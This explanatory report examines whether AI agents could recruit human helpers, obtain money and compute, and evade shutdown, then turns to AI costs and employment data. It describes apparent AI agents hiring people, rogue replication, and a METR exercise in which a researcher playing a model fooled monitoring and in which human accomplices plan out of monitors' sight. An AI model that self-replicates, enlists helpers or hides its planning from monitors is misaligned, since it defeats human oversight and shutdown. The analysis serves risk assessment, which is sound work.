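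A few tasks look more like attempts by an AI agent to extend what it could do. One account, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, specifying exact dimensions and holes for a camera, and explained, "I need a body." Thirty-one people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar consider the detail and the rapid posting consistent with an AI author, but they say they cannot rule out human operators behind accounts like this. Another account, apparently a coding assistant, posted seven software and design jobs. The developer using it may not have known that it was trying to hire people.

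Other tasks were clearly dubious. One employer offered $60 an hour for someone to take another person's place in job interviews and daily meetings, and a related post attracted 72 applications. Another offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and received 35 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute tasks like these to malicious humans, which makes the tasks ordinary misuse. The responses still suggest that some people will apply for work with obvious warning signs, although applying is a much smaller step than committing fraud.

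Workers on RentAHuman know less about their employer than the site's slogans imply. They expect to work for AI agents, but the site labelled the employer as human on 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task that came through the software channels. Unlike Yudkowsky's imagined helper, a RentAHuman worker may suspect that an AI system is involved, or even find it exciting. But the worker cannot reliably check and sees only one small piece of the plan.

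This makes it unclear whom a worker could hold responsible. JURIST notes that an agent usually works for a company or developer who connected it to the site, so there should be somebody to sue over unpaid wages or an injury. However, the worker may have no way to find out who that is. A worker who unknowingly takes part in a fraud could face police questioning while the employer remains anonymous. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest requiring the site to disclose whether an employer is an AI agent and to stop employers from closing a task without either paying or formally rejecting the applicants.

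An agent that kept running after its owner stopped being involved would raise a harder problem, because courts currently hold developers, deployers or operators responsible for what software does. Qu and colleagues discuss giving such agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine the agents and require them to carry insurance. They warn that an agent's creators could use full legal personhood to avoid liability, and they would also keep the people who enable or profit from an agent liable.

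### Working for a hidden employer

Some tasks on RentAHuman gave workers little idea of what their work was for. A system called GroundAssist posted seven tasks asking people to phone a public library and send what they learned to a web address, where software collected the answers with no human review. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that someone could use the same method to trick an organisation into giving away information, through callers who believe they are doing harmless research.

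A human employer could deceive a whole staff in a similar way. The organisers of a propaganda campaign, for example, might open a fake research centre and hire local people who believe the research is genuine. The staff would be helping the organisers, not an AI system, even if the organisers used a chatbot to write the centre's reports. An AI system doing this by itself would have to set up the organisation, pay the staff and keep up the deception.

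### What the helpers knew about the danger

People helped Truth Terminal, Automaton and RentAHuman for profit, out of curiosity or to get attention. Andreessen paid for an experiment that amused him, Wen bought servers for a technology he wanted to exist, and thousands of people looked for paid work on a site that offered little of it. But nobody has shown that any of them knowingly aided a dangerous system. Under the decision rule from the previous section, they could treat the expected harm as close to zero, so we can infer almost nothing from their choices about what they would do if it were large.

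Automaton comes closest to a real test, because the lack of a human operator was part of its appeal. Wen and the programmers who responded to him could read on the project's page that its agents were meant to copy themselves. Critics also warned publicly about the risk. COAI Research's *Position*, for example, linked such agents to a gradual loss of human power. So some people will support an agent designed to escape ordinary human control while that escape is still hypothetical. They might behave very differently towards an agent that had already caused serious harm.

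## How much would human help add to what an AI system could do?

How much a human helper adds to what an AI system could do alone varies by task, from almost nothing to a great deal. An agent that writes good software gains little from a few hours of a programmer's time. But if the same agent can't pass an identity check, someone with a passport can get it an account it couldn't open itself.

The value of human help also changes as models improve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI agents inside leading AI companies finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents did significantly worse on problems that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of adversaries. A helper who knew whom to trust and how to avoid attention might therefore have helped these agents more than one who could code.

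### Money

A small amount of starting money can run an agent for years if the agent is cheap to run. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of one dollar an hour for one system. At that rate, a gift the size of Andreessen's $50,000 would run one agent for more than five years. At $100 an hour, it would last three weeks.

Qu and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't have to be profitable all the time to support itself. A modest loan could decide whether an agent with uneven income survives. Suppose an agent costs $168 a week to run and earns either $400 or nothing each week, with equal probability. It makes money on average, but with no savings it has a 50% chance of running out of money in its first week. If a sponsor gives it $1,000, it would take six bad weeks in a row from the start to use up the money, and the chance of that is under 2%.

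A helper's name may be more useful to an AI system than the helper's money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems in commerce by AI agents, points out that rules on customer identity and money laundering are written for human account holders. If an agent controls the account, it is unclear who the customer is. If a helper opens the account, the bank has a human customer and this problem doesn't arise. Agents can do some business without a bank account, and a helper's account becomes slightly less useful as more services accept cryptocurrency for AI models and computing power.

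### The dispute over compute

AI risk researchers disagree about whether the world could cut a rogue AI off from compute. Some think it would be fairly easy. A rogue AI might make money from crimes that the police can't prevent, but it would have to spend that money at companies that sell or rent chips, and governments can restrict whom those companies serve. The more copies it ran, the easier it would be to notice. Others think purchases are too dispersed to control. AI chips already have many owners around the world, sellers differ in how much they ask their customers, and some countries might keep their rules lax to attract business.

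Much of this disagreement is about whether rogue AI could survive rather than whether it could grow. Someone can doubt that the authorities would find the last copy and still expect them to keep rogue AI away from most of the world's chips. Qu and colleagues take roughly this position when they write that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". They add that a few systems could still do a lot of damage if hard to shut down, as early malware did.

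A government that wants to restrict sales can start enforcement with the buyer of record, the person or company whose name is on the account. The police can question the buyer, a court can punish them and other sellers can refuse to deal with them. A real person with genuine papers can help an AI system get around the restrictions by making the purchase look ordinary.

US export controls offer a partial test of who is right. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which gives smugglers a strong financial motive. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's.

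The cases behind the estimate vary enormously in size. Many are allegations that prosecutors have not yet proved in court.

| Alleged source | Chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A college student | 6 | About 2 |
| A merchant in Shenzhen | 60 | 19 |
| A broker called "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Employees of the server maker Supermicro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |

One person may be able to supply a large amount of hardware. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of a California technology company with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy the equivalent of about 17,000 H100s. That would greatly increase what an AI system with no hardware could do, but it would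 be less than 0.1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and about a fortieth of what the AI company xAI had at the time.

Semiconductor technology continued to be smuggled to China even though the US Commerce Department announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for it over 12 months (Fortune, 2026). More than half of that money came from a single case about chipmaking equipment, so the total overstates the pressure on chip smugglers. Large orders do attract attention. One broker's $120 million order triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia, though Epoch AI still lists that broker's chips as allegedly smuggled.

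The smugglers sell to wealthy buyers in a country where reselling the chips is legal, whereas a rogue AI might have every government against it. But a rogue AI would need far fewer chips to survive than China needs to compete, and it could rent computers where they are instead of moving them across a border. Epoch AI's figures leave out rented computers outside China, so we can't use them to judge how well controls on renting would work.

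On this evidence, sellers probably couldn't block every purchase by a determined human buyer. Limiting a rogue AI to a small share of the world's AI compute looks much more achievable, since smugglers obtained only about 3% of it despite billions of dollars of demand.

### Staying in operation

An AI system that has money and compute still has to avoid shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *rogue replication* for when agents copy themselves, secure compute and evade shutdown, and so outlive their original task. Once such agents had spread across many organisations' systems, nobody would have the authority to shut them all down.

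METR analysed this threat in November 2024 and found no decisive barrier to the growth of a rogue population, but its researchers disagreed about the threat, and METR gave it lower priority than others. A common argument for ranking it lower is that rogue agents would have to evade the police while trying to keep up with AI companies that have far more compute. Meanwhile, those companies and their customers would be giving sensitive work to millions of other AI systems, some of which might be just as dangerous. Segerie (2024) took the opposite view in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, calling the threat under-discussed and arguing for a nonproliferation treaty before the world passes a point of no return.

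Models have since improved enough to make small rogue deployments plausible. But METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that agents inside AI companies could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

A separate exercise suggests that a human accomplice might change that. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing an AI model trying to get past the company's monitoring software. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors can read it, whereas a human accomplice can plan somewhere unmonitored. The researcher was an expert with access to internal systems, so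 an ordinary employee might add much less.

A helper outside the company could keep a copy of the model and start it after the authorities had shut down every running copy. The authorities would then have to find the helper as well as the servers.

But every helper might also expose the system. Suppose each has a 5% chance per year of doing so, through an arrest, a change of heart or careless talk. The chance that at least one exposes it within a year is then about 40% with ten helpers and about 92% with fifty. This assumes that the risks are independent and that any helper knows enough to expose the whole operation, though someone who did one small job would know much less.

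If rogue agents did spread worldwide, getting rid of them could cause severe damage. In a 2025 paper for RAND, a research organisation, Vermeer explored three options that the United States could in theory use alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from high altitude, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. The paper deliberately leaves out more local measures, so it does not show that ordinary policing would fail.

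### Fodor's critique

The writer James Fodor argued in 2022 that takeover scenarios, including Karnofsky's and Yudkowsky's, skip over the practical difficulties of scientific research, weapons and managing people. He thinks intelligence and a supply of willing workers would achieve less in all three areas than the scenarios assume.

Fodor doubts that more or cleverer researchers would speed up science much. He writes that the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without any obvious acceleration in scientific or economic progress. He thinks that institutions, the available data and earlier conceptual breakthroughs often determine how fast science advances. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the board game Go in about a day by playing against itself, but an artificial scientist could not do research that way because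 science has many unknowns and no fixed rules for winning.

Weapons and factories take even longer. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and fit out. Chip factories cost billions of dollars. Such projects need precision equipment, particular raw materials, repeated testing and skills that people learn only by doing the work. Fodor concludes that a group of people hired online could not build a revolutionary kind of factory from nothing in a few months, however brilliant the AI directing them, and secrecy would make the task even harder.

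He also questions whether an AI system could keep human followers loyal. Napoleon and Genghis Khan had a personal presence that a system communicating by text or video might lack. Bribes and threats can make people act, but successful leaders have not relied mainly on either. The system could put a front man in charge, but it would then depend on that person to keep everyone else loyal.

An AI system with money would still be vulnerable, because governments can freeze assets and obstruct transfers. If it somehow controlled its own territory, it would face blockades and sanctions instead. Fodor points to Vladimir Putin, who rules a large country and still struggles to impose his will on its neighbours. Fodor also finds it unclear how an AI system would learn to manage large numbers of people, since humans need years of practice and many never become good at it.

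### Replies to Fodor

People can do many useful tasks for an AI system without being loyal to it, just as a courier can deliver a parcel without admiring the sender. The system could also divide a project into small paid jobs, so that no worker sees enough of it to object. Relying on a human front man might be manageable too, since many people in history have ruled through figureheads, although some of those figureheads rebelled.

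Dividing up the work has drawbacks, however. Somebody has to check each piece and fit the pieces together, and a worker who doesn't know the purpose of a job may not notice when it has gone wrong. There is also little evidence so far, since employers on RentAHuman seem to have filled very few of their jobs.

Critics of Fodor's argument about research reply that AI would speed up far more than thinking, because it could also help gather evidence and build tools. A much more intelligent system might also need fewer experiments because it would choose them better, or it might replace some with simulations. If there were many routes to a decisive advantage, the system would need only one that required little testing.

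How much AI can speed up a project depends on how much of the work is physical. Imagine a ten-year project with four years of design and analysis followed by six years of building and testing. If AI makes the design and analysis ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 years. Even if they were instant, it would take six. Fodor's critics would say that better design also shortens testing, because fewer attempts fail. If it halved the six years, the project would take 3.4 years. Fodor and his critics disagree mainly about how much intelligence can shorten the building and testing.

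### What AI progress has changed

Fodor's general doubts about research have held up least well. AI has sped up work considerably where a computer can check the answer, as in software and mathematics. In the software projects in METR's assessment, agents did much more than answer questions or suggest ideas. Fodor's comparison with published papers was always somewhat weak, because the number of papers can rise without an equal rise in useful research.

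Fodor's doubts about social skills also look weaker. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and people now talk to them about work, money and their private lives. Ayrey put months of effort into Truth Terminal partly because he enjoyed its company. But managing a large secret organisation is much harder than charming one person, and METR found that agents were poor at stealth and strategic judgment, which supports Fodor on this point.

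The point about money is partly right. Qu and colleagues say that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the underlying network, which makes it harder to freeze than a bank account. But an agent has to spend its money somewhere, and the companies that sell it computing power usually have to obey courts. A human helper with a bank account lets the agent spend money in more places, but the authorities can freeze that account.

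Human helpers' loyalty matters almost as much as Fodor suggested when a task is long, but less when it is short. An AI system can replace a courier who quits, but it would have far more trouble replacing the legal owner of its servers, who could sell them, demand more money or call the police. A better model would still depend on the owner, although it would have more bargaining power if it could quickly move its work elsewhere.

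His argument about equipment and testing has held up best. AI can speed up the design of a machine, but materials still have to arrive, parts still wear out and some experiments take months. Hired workers can't avoid these delays unless they already have the right facilities. The argument is weaker for a system that a company has put in charge of a working laboratory or factory, because the company has already bought the equipment and hired the staff.

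## When is AI cheaper than the worker it replaces?

An AI system may do some of a firm's work for less than the firm pays its staff, which gives firms a more ordinary reason than private helpers have to give it access and compute. Whether it costs less depends on the task, and the fee for the AI is often a small part of the full cost.

### Replacing tasks

Economists usually analyse automation by task, because a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), a firm automates a task when a machine can produce the same output for less. They call the resulting loss of work for people the *displacement effect*.

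Suppose a clerk at an insurance company spends half the day entering claims into a database and the other half talking to customers. If AI takes over the data entry, the company needs half as many clerk hours per claim and might dismiss half its clerks. But if lower costs let it cut prices and it then handles more than twice as many claims, it will need more clerk hours than before.

New tasks can also add to the demand for labour, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *reinstatement effect*. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. However, the two effects need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

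Workers may do worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than they are. The firm still replaces them, but it saves too little to cut its prices much or expand.

The effect on paid hours also depends on how quickly AI improves. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) simulated an economy in which AI suddenly became more efficient, and paid hours immediately fell by 4.6%. When the same improvement was spread over seven years, hours fell by about a quarter of a percent and then recovered. The result depends on their assumptions about how quickly businesses expand. Both economists work at micro1, an AI company.

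### The full cost comparison

For a single task, AI is cheaper than a worker if

*f* + *r* + *eL* < *w*

Here *f* is the AI fee, *r* is the cost of human review and of any work the AI passes to a person, *e* is the error rate, *L* is the average cost of an error, and *w* is the cost of having a person do the whole task. Esposito and Zhang use a similar rule that counts review and correction in hours of paid work, so a pay rise increases the cost of checking the AI as well as the cost of the worker.

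In an illustrative example, a customer support request costs $6 when a person handles it. The AI fee is $0.50, the AI passes one request in ten to a person, and 2% of requests end in an error that costs $40 to fix.

| Cost per request | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI fee | | $0.50 |
| Requests passed to a person | 10% of $6 | $0.60 |
| Errors | 2% of $40 | $0.80 |
| **Total** | | **$1.90** |

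The firm saves $4.10 per request. That saving would disappear if the error rate reached about 12%, or if the fee rose ninefold, to $4.60. So in this example, misjudging the error rate could easily matter more than a change in the price of AI.

A fair comparison must also count the errors people make. If support staff made a $40 error in 1% of cases, each request they handled would cost $6.40 on average, including errors, and AI would stay cheaper until its error rate reached about 13%.

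The firm may not pay for all the errors, though. Suppose that $30 of the $40 is an externality, perhaps because customers waste hours sorting out a wrong bill. At an error rate of 15%, the firm would count a cost of $2.60 per request and a saving of $3.40. The full cost would be $7.10, or $1.10 more than having a person do the work. Unless enough customers complained or left, the firm would have no financial reason to switch back.

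### How much checking is worth paying for

Firms can reduce errors by having someone check the AI's work, but checking can use up most of the saving. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks in *GDPval*, a test of realistic professional work, about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. That comparison left out review, which took an average of 109 minutes and cost $86 per task, according to *GDPval* (2025). With experts reviewing every output and redoing the failures, GPT-5, a 2025 model, was only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as a person working alone.

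Newer models fail less often, so experts have less to redo. But *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that even a perfect model could not make the work more than 3.6 times as fast if a reviewer still spent the same time checking each task. Much larger savings require reviewers to check faster or check less.

Lijo, an independent researcher, worked out when it makes sense for a firm to stop checking a model's drafts. In one of his examples, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while an error that slips through creates ten hours of work later. Checking is then worthwhile if the model makes errors in more than about 0.85% of drafts. To be 95% confident that a model was below that threshold, the firm would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

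Reviewers who trust a model too much look efficient to a manager who sees only their time sheets. In this example, reviewers who believe that errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes per task, but the extra errors outweigh that saving and leave a net loss of about 33 minutes per task.

Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told a reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. A reviewer that knew the true rate let none through. Human reviewers may behave differently, but they too have an incentive to save time when someone else will bear the consequences of a mistake.

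### The cost of getting started

A firm may also have to pay to connect the AI to its systems and train its staff. If that cost $100,000 in the support example, the firm would need to handle about 24,400 requests to recover the money.

Early research on AI that interprets images found that start-up costs were the main obstacle to automation. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) described a bakery with five bakers who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating this would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of building and running the system. Across the US economy, the researchers found that automation would save firms money only on tasks that made up 23% of the wages they paid for visual work.

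That figure is now largely outdated because it is based on the assumption that each firm would develop its own system. Firms can now rent general-purpose models that already handle images and share the cost of development with millions of other customers.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, estimated that individual firms could profitably automate about 11% of the labour costs of visual tasks, and a much larger share if all firms used a common AI service. It also found that it was often cheapest to automate part of a task and leave the hard cases to people, because the last few percentage points of accuracy cost far more than the earlier ones.

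### What firms paid instead of freelancers

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records of what firms actually paid, which are better evidence than a model of costs. The records come from Ramp, a company that handles card payments and bills for businesses, where Ryan Stevens is a director. He used its data from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025 to study firms that had hired workers through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr.

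Payments to online freelance sites fell from 0.66% of total spending in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Payments to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used online freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

Firms might have cut back on freelancers anyway, so these figures alone don't show that AI caused the fall. Stevens therefore used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares how much two groups changed over the same period. He grouped firms by how heavily they had relied on online freelancers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, because he expected the firms that relied on freelancers most to have the most to gain from AI.

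For example, if heavy users cut freelancers from 20% of their spending to 4%, while light users went from 2% to 1%, the estimated effect would be 16 minus 1, or 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a weak economy. The estimate is right only if both groups' shares would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT.

Stevens estimated that the heaviest users of freelancers cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users, and raised the AI share by 0.8 points. He concluded that they spent about $0.03 more on AI for each $1 less on freelancers. The figure was $0.30 for a group that had relied on freelancers somewhat less, but that group's cut in freelance spending was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure probably lies between the two.

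The lower figure is also less exact than it sounds. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, and Stevens's summary of the saving as "20 to 25x" implies $0.04 to $0.05.

A bigger problem is that the groups' spending may have been following different trends before ChatGPT. The heaviest users of freelancers were already cutting back between late 2021 and early 2022. Some firms would have been in that group because they had hired freelancers for an unusually large project, and their spending would have dropped when it ended. If two-thirds of the fall had nothing to do with AI, the $0.03 would become $0.09.

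Stevens could see what the firms paid but not what they got for it, so it is also unclear whether they bought the same amount of work. A firm might have ordered fewer logos or accepted worse ones. Its employees might also have used ChatGPT to write articles that a freelancer used to write, in which case their time should be included in the cost of using AI. The data also leave out AI from Google and Microsoft and the cost of extra engineers. In the support example, the fee is $0.08 for each dollar of labour replaced, but the full cost is $0.32.

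Some of the omissions would instead make the estimate too high. By the end of the period, the firms were spending far more on AI than they had ever spent on online freelancers, so most of the AI must have been for something else. If the heaviest users also bought extra AI for other purposes, the estimate overstates what it cost them to replace freelancers.

Stevens works for Ramp, and both benefit from attention to its data. In *AI's first substitution*, Ramp advertises "roughly 25x cost savings". But Ramp does not sell the AI models in the study, so it has less to gain than an AI developer would. Stevens also reports the early difference between the groups and warns that his results do not show a fall in total employment.

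Freelancers are unusually easy to replace because they often do small, well-defined tasks and a client can stop hiring them without paying severance. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that online freelance markets are a small part of the labour market and reveal little about what happens inside teams and firms. The payments data are good evidence that many firms moved money from online freelancers to AI, but weak evidence of how much an average employer could save.

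### Paying less without replacing anyone

AI can lower what a firm pays for work even if a person still does it. In the support example, a worker would have to charge about $1.44 per request instead of $6 to match the cost of AI and keep the job. This is below $1.90 because the lower rate would also apply to the requests that the AI passes to people.

Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers between May and August 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. One woman, who works in marketing and search engine optimisation, said that clients sometimes offered her less, saying, "I can do this with AI, too." This claim can lower a freelancer's pay even if the client doesn't use AI or know whether it would do the job well, as long as the freelancer believes the client might leave.

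Another freelancer said his community had an informal rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but people were now doing it for $1 to $3. He mainly blamed inexperienced freelancers who undercut everyone else, and to a lesser extent design templates and AI.

Clients also gave the cheaper part of some jobs to AI and hired people for the rest. A web developer told Hasan that clients often built 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, got stuck, and needed a fairly senior developer to finish it. This is the kind of partial automation that Li and colleagues describe.

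Only three of the 30 freelancers described pressure on prices directly, and Hasan did not interview their clients. Most of the participants were students he found through personal contacts and Facebook groups. The interviews show how AI can reduce pay without replacing anyone, but not how often this happens.

### Firms that found AI more expensive than staff

In 2026, some companies started spending more on AI than on the people who used it. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees", according to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026). Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then limited each employee's AI spending to $1,500 a month, Fortune (2026) reported.

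Such bills are far from typical. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the heaviest users in Ramp's data spent about $7,500 per employee each month. The recruitment news site ERE reported that the median company spent only about $11 per employee.

A firm can have a large AI bill even if AI costs less than a person for the same task. AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, and agents use many more tokens than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80% but a firm uses 20 times as many, its bill quadruples. The firm may be getting much more work done, or it may be paying for work that nobody needs. Several technology companies encouraged waste by ranking employees by how many tokens they used or rewarding them for using more, a fad known as "tokenmaxxing".

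In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord raises a related concern that agents may be managing longer tasks only at rapidly rising cost. A firm deciding whether to replace a worker needs to compare the AI's cost with the cost of a person doing the same task. An agent might use $1 of tokens on a task that would take $20 of human labour, and a better agent might use $50 on a task that would take $1,000. The bill is 50 times as high, but the AI still costs 5% as much as the person.

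*Artificial Effort* (2026) compared models on short tasks like those in online experiments. It found that the most accurate models got 82.5% of tasks right for less than $0.25 per task, a fraction of what people typically earn for similar work. That is cheap if someone can easily spot the wrong answers, but in the support example, an error rate of 17.5% would make AI more expensive than staff.

Most of the companies with very large bills were using AI alongside their employees, so they had to judge whether the extra output was worth the money. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested an engineer on $500,000 a year should be using $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens. The spending would pay off only if it added more than $250,000 to the value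 of the engineer's work. A senior Uber executive said the company could not see productivity gains that clearly justified the cost.

*AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by the software company Cloudera in which 89% of organisations said they had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans in 2026 because of token costs. A redesign could mean switching to a cheaper model, so the survey does not show that 89% found workers cheaper than AI.

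Earlier data from Anthropic suggested that price had little effect on how businesses used AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that its business customers used Claude most for programming and similar work, even though those tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks. Programmers are also expensive, so AI can save more on their work even when it costs more to use. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its prices as unimportant, and it collected the data before customers received their largest AI bills.

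Prices could also rise. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer service request it resolves, which is more than many offshore workers cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive and AI companies to stop subsidising their customers. In the support example, a $3 fee would raise the total to $4.40, still less than the worker who costs $6 but more than an offshore worker who costs $3. A firm that had already dismissed its support staff would also have to pay to hire and train new ones, so it might keep using AI at a price that would have stopped it from switching in the first place.

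## Do hiring and payroll data show AI replacing workers?

If AI can do some work more cheaply than staff, firms that adopt it may employ fewer people than they otherwise would. Researchers cannot observe how many people those firms would have employed without AI, and AI spread just as interest rates rose sharply and technology companies cut back after a hiring boom. Any of these could have reduced hiring after 2022, so a study's value depends mostly on how well it separates their effects.

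### Copilot and the timing of contract reviews

The best-designed study so far is Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which examines GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as programmers type and answers their questions about code. It covers 5,414 multinational firms that already stored and managed their code on GitHub and together employ 38% of the US programming workforce.

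Raymond and Dillon used the dates of firms' regular contract reviews with GitHub rather than simply comparing firms with and without Copilot. That comparison would mislead, because the firms that adopted Copilot were larger and had hired more people each month before Copilot existed. Programmers at large firms usually cannot install new software without approval from lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff. A contract review already brings these people together, so it is an easy time to consider a new product.

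GitHub launched Copilot for large organisations in January 2023, and the researchers used the review dates on record in December 2022. A firm with a February review tended to get Copilot sooner than one with a November review, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with how many programmers either firm wanted. If hiring then slows earlier at the first firm than at the second, Copilot is a likely cause.

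A year after their reviews, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for a review. The table shows the effects on technical staff (people who build, test, secure or support software). The ranges are calculated from the study's published margins of error.

| Outcome a year after the review | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, average across reviewed firms | 7.6% lower | 0.5% to 14% lower |
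| Staff leaving, average across reviewed firms | 2.9% higher | 5% lower to 12% higher |
| Number of staff, average across reviewed firms | 1.6% lower | 5% lower to 2% higher |
| Hiring, firms that adopted because of the review | 29% lower | 61% lower to 9% higher |

The 29% figure comes from scaling up the average fall of 7.6%. Only about a fifth of firms had Copilot because of the review, so if they account for all of that fall, their own hiring must have fallen about five times as much. Simple division gives 38%, while Raymond and Dillon's method, which uses logarithms and quarterly data, gives 29%. With a drop of that size, a firm that would normally make 55 technical hires a quarter would make about 39. The range for the 29% estimate includes zero, so the evidence for the 7.6% average fall is stronger.

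The study found no clear rise in resignations or dismissals. The slowdown in hiring also had little immediate effect on workforce size. The average firm had 823 technical employees and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% fall means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of its technical staff.

Most of the fall in hiring was among junior programmers. Among firms that adopted because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones showed no clear change. Firms did become choosier about experienced engineers, and those hired after a review had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have a graduate degree. The fall in junior hiring is somewhat surprising, because experiments usually find that AI helps novices most. But if a tool makes each junior programmer much faster, a firm may need fewer of them.

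Something else at contract reviews, such as a general decision to cut budgets, might have slowed technical hiring. Raymond and Dillon tested this by looking at the hiring of accountants, which a wider freeze on office hiring would probably have reduced too, and found no fall. They also found no fall in technical hiring after reviews held before Copilot's launch. This second test is limited because it covers only the six months after each review, and most of the slowdown linked to Copilot came later than that.

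The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. Agents that carry out whole programming tasks could have a larger effect. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs Dillon, and Raymond has held a Microsoft fellowship. Microsoft has conflicting interests in the results, because evidence that Copilot saves labour could attract customers, but evidence that it keeps graduates out of work could embarrass the company.

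### Young workers in exposed jobs

The fall in junior hiring seems to extend beyond programming. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which pays staff on behalf of US employers. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by AI exposure and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

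Between 2022 and 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and slower hiring explains most of the gap among the young.

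Almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 19% of the more exposed jobs. Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that such comparisons can exaggerate a loss when people move between the two groups. For example, a graduate who becomes a nurse because nobody is hiring programmers lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed group.

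Employment in the ADP sample grew by 6% overall during the period and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

They also do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap among young workers. Some evidence suggests it did, since the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the new results, adds that estimates allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

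Government records show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) compared industries within each state instead of occupations. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12.4% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, according to Meng and Chen, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from fewer hires. Tucker estimates that interest rates and other monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of it.

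The fall in hiring began almost immediately after ChatGPT's release. Few firms could have automated much within weeks using the models of late 2022, so the timing counts against the idea that AI had taken over the work.

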